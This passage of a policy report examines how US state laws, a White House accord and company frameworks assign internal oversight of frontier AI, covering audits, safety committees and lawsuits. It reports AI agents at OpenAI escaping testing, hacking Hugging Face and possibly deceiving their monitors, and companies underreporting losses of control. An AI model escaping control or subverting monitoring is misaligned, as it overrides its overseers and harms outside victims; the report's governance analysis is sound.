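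Legislators made many concessions between the two hearings. They dropped the audit clause, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They seem to have dropped the audit clause as part of a political bargain over the burden on companies, not because they thought audits would not work. Even that clause would not have required audits for the first four years.

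New York arrived at a similar law through a different process. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint was about the whole bill and did not mention audits.

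The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. Much of the new text came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and by then California's law had no audit clause. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might be able to use that power to make companies publish more about who approves releases, but it probably couldn't require them to hire auditors.

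### What an Illinois auditor must examine

From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois Act. That section requires them to follow the framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state and avoid misleading statements. Incident reports and whistleblowers are covered in other sections, so an auditor could complete the required work without checking whether the company had told the state about an incident or had run its anonymous channel properly.

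The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and include any recommendations for improvement. This is mostly a compliance review, so the auditor would not have to decide whether the weapons test in the nine-day launch was adequate.

The report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. Of all the provisions in the three laws, this one comes closest to addressing independence in practice. An auditor can easily verify designation from an organisation chart, but empowerment is harder to verify. An ambitious auditor could check whether the risk officer has a budget, receives unfavourable results and can hold a release, while a less ambitious one could note only that a named vice-president has written authority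 over the framework. The Act does not define "internal controls", as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so much will depend on how the first auditors interpret the phrase.

Suppose the auditor finds that the risk officer has no power because she learns of launches from the company newsletter and has never been able to change a launch date. The auditor should report this. However, the Act only requires the company to have an auditor assess the risk officer's power, not to give her any. Unless the company's framework promised her more, the company has broken no rule and has no duty to accept the auditor's recommendations. Pressure to change would have to come from people who read the report.

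The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Unlike the outside evaluators in the EU Code, an Illinois auditor would be entitled to see the launch records but would not have to test the model. In the nine-day launch, the auditor could ask for both scores and the message in which someone chose between them.

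The access clause mentions materials but not interviews. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors ordinarily question staff, so a company that refused interviews would look bad. It could still restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. Those limits are understandable for model weights or security plans, but would be more troublesome for ordinary emails about launch dates.

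### Who chooses, pays and reads the auditor

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The state does not license or approve auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brought in a few such experts could qualify, as could a safety organisation with enough auditing skill.

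The Illinois Act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also disclose its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts among the people who did the work. The Act expressly allows ordinary fees, so they cannot count as a forbidden financial interest. It does not require companies to change auditors after some years, nor does it expressly stop an auditor from selling the company other services. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in industries where companies pay their own auditors.

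The report goes first to the company. The Act does not require it to reach the board, although an internal auditor's report normally would. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but must describe and justify what it removed.

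The audit clause gives state officials no clear right to see the whole report. If they ask for access, the company must grant it "with redactions". But another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand an unredacted report in an investigation. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

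The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. Since the duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, an auditor who began that month would have almost no conduct under the framework to examine. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

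In Illinois, a company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company above the threshold, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, and it is far less for the largest developers. EU fines can reach 3% of annual revenue. A published finding of non-compliance would probably worry a large company more than the penalty would, especially if the company was selling shares or bidding for government contracts.

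### The arguments over mandatory audits

Pritzker said the law made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). State senator Edly-Allen argued that AI's promise in medicine and science came with a responsibility to confront its catastrophic risks (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). These are reasons to have some safety law, while the case for audits in particular is that the state would otherwise have to rely on documents companies write about themselves. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, treats this move from disclosure to independent verification as the law's main novelty.

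Critics argue that such laws harm innovation and favor some companies over others. Newsom made the first argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". An Illinois audit seems less likely to do that than a licensing system would, because it takes place once a year, releases don't have to wait for it, and the fee would be modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The larger burdens would be the demands on scarce safety staff's time and the risk that secrets leak. Companies may also have to satisfy several states at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. However, the three frontier laws overlap so much that a company could probably use one framework for all of them.

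The revenue threshold lends some support to the charge that these laws pick winners. A company with $490 million in revenue falls below it and would need neither a framework nor an auditor, even if its model were as dangerous as one from a company above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would put small companies at a disadvantage, because a fixed audit cost would take a larger share of their revenue than of Google's. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer and fit the risk better, but a company would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied to it.

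Newsom's warning about a false sense of security is a stronger objection to the Illinois audit than either of these, because readers could wrongly conclude from a clean compliance report that the company's models are safe.

### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older state laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance.

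Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, the company had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

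OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53's narrow wording may help explain the choice of older laws. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the public accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe neither. The state could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, but it would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

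The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's safety duties. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but the state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to stop those practices. Such an order could in principle go further than any of the three statutes by making OpenAI change who oversees its experiments. SB 53 may still matter in the case, since a breach of it could count as an unlawful business practice.

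Only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois Acts give private parties no right to sue. In November 2026 four non-profit organisations brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation.

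### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; only a federal statute, a valid regulation issued under a statute, or a court ruling can do that.

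The order did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. Levi and colleagues were still advising companies then on how to deal with several sets of state rules. The Illinois audit is probably the provision most vulnerable to any federal challenge, because it burdens companies more than disclosure does.

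The state laws also provide for a federal standard. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can each designate a federal rule on incident reporting, and a company that follows it satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. In Illinois, following a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole Act, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. A voluntary pledge such as the White House accord of September 2026 probably would not qualify, because Illinois can designate only a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A federal standard without audits could therefore replace California's incident-reporting requirement but not Illinois's audit requirement, unless Congress pre-empted the Illinois law.

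## What have AI companies promised US officials about internal oversight?

AI companies have twice made promises to US officials about internal oversight. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose its restructuring. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, signed a short voluntary pledge at the White House. Congress has passed no law on who inside an AI company should judge the safety of its models.

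### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The text of the pledge is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

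Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord in person, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU Code, did not sign the accord.

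Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. In December the companies and the White House agreed dates for them.

| Layer | What the company promises | Closest role in the three lines model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Risk owner | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
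| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Unclear: risk monitoring function or internal audit | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessor | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended | None, since the three lines are inside the company | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| Board committee | An independent committee oversees the work, receives reports from the people running and checking the controls, and ensures that someone fixes any problems | The board | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

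The internal team is the hardest layer to place. Like internal auditors, the team must check whether controls work, and the passage on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", so the drafters may have had an audit unit in mind. But the team must also see that problems get fixed, which internal auditors normally leave to management. A company could make the team an audit unit that reports to the board, a risk office under a chief risk officer, or a few engineers who answer to the head of research. The accord requires the company to "empower" the team, but doesn't specify who should manage it.

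None of the accord's layers gives anyone the job of challenging a launch. In the story of the nine-day launch, the weapons test would count as an internal control. The internal team would ask whether the control had worked as intended, and the company could reply that it had run its standard test and recorded the score. The accord doesn't give the team power to hold the release. It also allows the head of product to manage the team, whereas the EU Code bars anyone responsible for product development from being the executive who monitors risk.

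The outside assessor has the same limited task, and the company decides what "as intended" means. The assessor could still find serious problems, such as a monitor that someone had switched off or alerts that nobody read. Finding them matters, given that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told it. But the assessor wouldn't have to consider whether the controls were good enough, so the work is closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review. Even the compliance review may be weak, since a company can choose an "auditor or evaluator" and might hire a firm that tests models but has never examined how a company makes decisions.

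### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026, they agreed on dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

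The timetable will limit the first round of oversight. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for their controls, and the board committee should review compliance by the day those standards are due. At that first meeting, the directors will probably learn whom the company has hired and what it plans to do, but little about whether the controls work. Even so, the six companies should have outside auditors a year before Illinois's binding audit duty begins.

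The task, or at least its wording, also changed between September and December. In September the companies promised an independent assessment of their controls. In the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, they agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That sentence omits the word "independent", and both the team and the auditor now seem to be monitoring models rather than checking the work of those who do. This may only be loose drafting by a press office. But if a company took it literally, its auditor would be doing part of management's job, and nobody would be auditing the result.

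Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no clear penalty for missing a date and no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The companies must monitor "critical areas", which the December commitments do not define. Neither Faisal nor The Jerusalem Post names an auditor that any of the six has appointed under the accord. The four layers also do not require companies to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government, so outsiders might learn only that a company had hired an auditor.

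The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't specify who may carry one out or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance, so stricter rules might well bring it business, but her example is a fair reading of what the accord would allow. The Illinois law at least bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit.

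The task force comes closest to an enforcer. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the accord doesn't give the task force any power to punish a company, and the task force has little time. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a 120-day window started when the task force's charter was adopted on 15 October. The window would end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report covering "model control and accountability", which might lead to something firmer. It isn't clear who would check on the companies in the meantime if the task force finished on schedule.

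State law might make some of the promises enforceable indirectly. If a company wrote the four layers into its published safety framework, failing to maintain them could violate California's SB 53, at least until the company amended the framework. A company that announced an independent audit and then hired a firm it controlled might also face a claim that it had misled the public. In both cases, the accord would be evidence of what the company had promised, and a state attorney general would have to enforce the law.

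### The case for a voluntary pledge

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among AI companies. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

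Trump's most specific argument was about expertise. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Outsiders do know less than a company's own staff, and regulators have trouble hiring people who can interpret a borderline test result. But the accord relies on outsiders who can examine the models, or at least the controls around them. If a private auditor can do that work, a government could require it by law, as Illinois has done.

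A better argument for the pledge is that it can take effect sooner than a law. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered earlier legislative proposals "obsolete" because the technology had moved on, and called consensus "elusive". The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, whereas the law signed in Illinois gave companies until 2028. A short pledge is also easier to revise than a statute. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino, and the text acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

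Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, disagreed with the whole approach. Duball quotes him arguing that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competition between companies, which pushes them into unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. A pledge doesn't change that incentive much. A company that delays a model because its internal team objected still loses ground to a rival that breaks its pledge by not delaying, and the rival loses only some reputation if anyone finds out.

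The case for self-policing weakened that day. While the companies' leaders were in Washington, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, emails showed that executives had pressed for faster testing and that the models did not receive appropriate security checks. OpenAI already had a safety framework, safety staff, and a board committee with more power than anything in the accord.

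### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and for years a non-profit board controlled its commercial business. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, which can attract ordinary investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose. State attorneys general oversee charities, so Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, could each have sued to block the plan. OpenAI therefore had good reason to bargain, especially since part of a large investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

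On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a statement of no objection with conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. When those directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

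The conditions also require the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, to remain part of the Foundation's board instead of moving to the corporation's. The committee oversees the safety and security processes for developing and releasing models throughout the OpenAI group. Under Delaware's terms, it can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risks fall below the thresholds at which the company's own rules would block the release.

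That last power would have mattered in the nine-day launch. The head of product could argue for release because the model had scored below the cut-off in the standard run, and under most safety frameworks that argument would be strong. A committee with OpenAI's powers could accept the score and still require three more weeks of testing. The EU Code, the three state laws and the White House accord don't give any named body inside the company this authority.

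The membership rules are weaker. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the corporation. At the time of the restructuring, the chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who did not sit on the corporation's board. That minimum would allow every committee member except the chair to sit on both boards. Directors who do so have to help the corporation succeed while also considering whether to stop its next product. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions should reduce this conflict, but it would be hard to prove that a director had been thinking about revenue.

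The chair can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the material its directors regularly receive, including on safety and security. This gives the committee an advantage over one that waits for an annual report. But if the board papers on the nine-day launch showed only that the model had passed, the chair would learn no more than the directors did. The committee could use its oversight powers to ask for the full results, but it would first need a reason to suspect that there was more to see.

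OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so it could not dissolve the committee without the attorney general knowing. Delaware's published list of conditions does not require the committee to disclose its decisions about releases. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has been strict, has never needed to be, or has simply agreed with management.

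The Hugging Face attack came nine months after the conditions took effect. Neither Basu nor Duball mentions the committee when describing the earlier warnings. If the warnings never reached the committee, its right to information was too weak. If it received them and let the work continue, the problem was how it used its powers. The attack also happened during an internal evaluation, not after a product launch. A committee whose best-known power is to halt releases may pay less attention to earlier work, even though its remit includes development.

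### One company's conditions and six companies' pledge

The conditions on OpenAI are more precise than the accord because the attorneys general had something the company wanted. They could insist on a particular committee, a chair who was not a director of the corporation, and the power to stop a release. The White House made no permission depend on the accord, and it needed wording that six competitors with very different structures would sign on the same day. Unsurprisingly, the accord leaves each company to decide what "independent" means.

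The attorneys general are also better placed to enforce what they obtained. They have continuing authority over the Foundation as a charity and could probably go to court if OpenAI stripped the committee of its powers. A case claiming that the committee had used those powers timidly would be much harder to bring. The caption of Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack cites no charity law.

But this kind of bargain is hard to repeat. OpenAI needed the states' cooperation because a charity controlled it, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have no charitable parent whose assets a state must protect. The attorneys general also lost much of their leverage once the restructuring was complete. If they now wanted OpenAI to hire an outside auditor or publish the committee's decisions, they would have to persuade the company, sue it, or wait until it needed something from them again. A pledge by six companies,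 even a loose one, at least reduces the worry that the company with the strictest oversight will fall behind the others.

OpenAI is subject to both arrangements, and they could strengthen each other. The accord provides for an outside auditor, which Delaware's list does not include, but it has no power to halt a release. If OpenAI used the Safety and Security Committee as its board committee under the accord, the auditor would report directly to people who could stop a model from shipping. The auditor might also tell them about a second test score that management had left out of the board papers. The accord does not require OpenAI to choose that committee, so it could instead form a new one from the corporation's own directors.

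## What have companies set up, and how much can outsiders check from published documents?

Outsiders learn who judges risk inside an AI company mainly from the company's own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish two frameworks, a voluntary one and one meant to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. The voluntary frameworks give more detail about who decides what, but the legally required ones are easier for a state to enforce.

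### Who holds the four roles at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table below shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents assign the EU Code's four roles. Anthropic's column follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's column combines the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 15 April 2025, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet the EU Code and SB 53. A role is "named" if a document gives it to an identifiable person or body, and "vague" if the document describes the work without making clear who does it.

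| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Named: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors | Named: the Safety and Security Committee, and the board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes |
| Ownership | Named: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions | Named: the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions |
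| Monitoring | Named: the Responsible Scaling Officer | Named: the Safety Advisory Group, but no individual executive |
| Assurance | Vague: regular internal reviews, and an outside review of procedures about once a year | Vague: "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", and outside audits of security controls |
| Internal audit unit | Absent | Absent |
| Can those who monitor risk also run research or products? | The policy does not rule it out | The rules on the group's membership do not rule it out |

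A named role can still lack independence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, both monitors risk and approves launches. AIWI, a group that tracks whistleblowing policies at AI companies, names Jared Kaplan as the officer, and Gallagher describes him as Anthropic's chief scientist in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If Kaplan still holds both posts and runs research, the EU Code would probably bar him from serving as Anthropic's executive for monitoring risk. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, so it may have given that job to someone else.

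Anthropic's policy gives the evaluation lead in the nine-day launch a possible way to reach the board. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report and colleagues point out its weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. If the evaluation lead commented that the model scored above the cut-off when it had better tools, the directors would receive her comment in writing.

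The board and the Trust would normally receive a report after the decision, and a launch could fall between two reports. They have to approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which claims that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats this as a special case.

At OpenAI, the evaluation lead's results would go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group could conclude that the model had crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it had not, or ask for "deep dive" research, which for the ambiguous weapons test could mean the three extra weeks of testing. However, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes all the final decisions, and can do so without the group. Under the framework, the group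 cannot "filibuster" these decisions, but the board can reverse them.

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving, and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that the new executive would lead both teams. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI says the team still exists.

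If the reports of the merger are right, OpenAI's safety staff now answer to someone who also runs research. The EU Code would bar that person from being the company's monitoring executive, but OpenAI could have given the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. The published framework doesn't identify who holds the role. It is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI must send to the AI Office, so officials there may know.

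Assurance is the weakest of the four roles at both companies. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it does not assess whether the policy is adequate. The policy promises regular internal reviews but does not specify who carries them out. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the 2026 framework. If the same lawyers conduct the compliance reviews, they are checking the company against a text they helped to write, and the framework does not require them to report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues observe that internal assurance has received little attention in AI compared with outside evaluations and safety frameworks.

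### OpenAI before and after the EU Code

OpenAI published its older framework three months before the EU Code and wrote the newer one partly to satisfy the Code, so the two allow a fairly clean before-and-after comparison.

The clearest change is in the list of risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research. Its 2026 framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the same four categories. The new coverage of manipulation is thin. OpenAI divides the other three categories into tiers of increasing capability but sets none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

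Some procedures are also stricter. Under the older framework, OpenAI would "review and potentially update" the document at least once a year. It now also promises, for the purposes of the Code, to write and carry out a plan to correct any departures found in a yearly assessment. It will publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk in the EU.

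But how OpenAI decides on launches does not seem to have changed. The 2026 framework refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 one for details, and in that appendix the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the older one was still the foundation of its approach. The section on who is responsible for risk is one page long and doesn't mention resources or risk culture. METR's template has a heading for each, although METR does not present the template as an ideal.

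The mandates clearly caused OpenAI to write the new document, since the company says the document explains how it meets its legal duties. It is harder to tell whether the mandates changed anything else. The published framework would be the same whether the Irish directors question managers closely about each model or approve whatever they receive from California.

### Anthropic's split between voluntary and legal commitments

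Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer in May 2025, under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so neither the EU Code nor SB 53 created the post. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other legal requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such transparency practices later.

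Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026. Gallagher reports that the company dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

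Gallagher suggests that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". The timing fits her view, because after the split Anthropic could loosen the voluntary policy without changing the document that California enforces. But competition explains the rewrite at least as well. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The company might well have rewritten the policy even without SB 53, and there is not enough public evidence to tell.

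Karnofsky's account also points to a risk in strict frameworks. The more a company stands to lose when a threshold is crossed, the more pressure there is on whoever interprets the test. An evaluation lead would need more protection if an ambiguous score could halt development for months than if it could delay a launch by three weeks.

Some of Anthropic's internal checks have become stronger since the rewrite. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 gave the Trust the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Complaints about the officer previously went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI, but under version 3.4 at least one recipient must be a board member. SB 53's rule that directors must hear about employees' disclosures may have influenced the change in how complaints are handled, but neither SB 53 nor the Code required Anthropic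 to give the Trust more power.

### Public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index based partly on these documents. For the late 2025 edition, the institute compared companies' frameworks with the EU Code. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) has columns for eight companies but lists frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (22 September 2025), Meta (14 July 2025) and xAI (20 August 2025). It lists none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

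Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers the audit provisions in companies' frameworks, which differ widely. One framework requires regular third-party audits of security controls for the more capable models. Another mentions auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and a third doesn't mention internal or external audits. Even the strongest of these provisions concerns security, so an auditor could confirm that a model's weights were safe from theft without examining who approved its launch.

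The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which can bring out facts they have not published, though the answers are self-reported. *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) contains Anthropic's answers. On whistleblowing, companies could link to a public policy, explain why theirs was private, state that they had none, or decline to answer. Anthropic pointed to its transparency web page and said it expected to share more soon.

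Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. This is fairly informative, because a company that had such an officer would have little reason to keep quiet about it. High scores are weaker evidence, since a company can raise its score by adding a sentence to its framework.

A company's published description of its security measures can be far from its practice. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes the statement that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models normally run in isolated environments with limited outside connections. A scorer could reasonably have given OpenAI credit for this in June, but the attack on Hugging Face came in July. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted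 in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power required.

Outsiders may also miss smaller breaches unless the company discloses them, because the policy alone doesn't show whether the company followed it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. This shortfall was more serious because it could make a model look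 less capable than it was. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The late 2025 index used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company issued five more versions between February and July 2026. OpenAI's July reorganisation could make a score for independence out of date even if the documents used for the score haven't changed.

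### When outsiders allege a breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's article for the group describes several disputes from 2025 and 2026 and the companies' replies.

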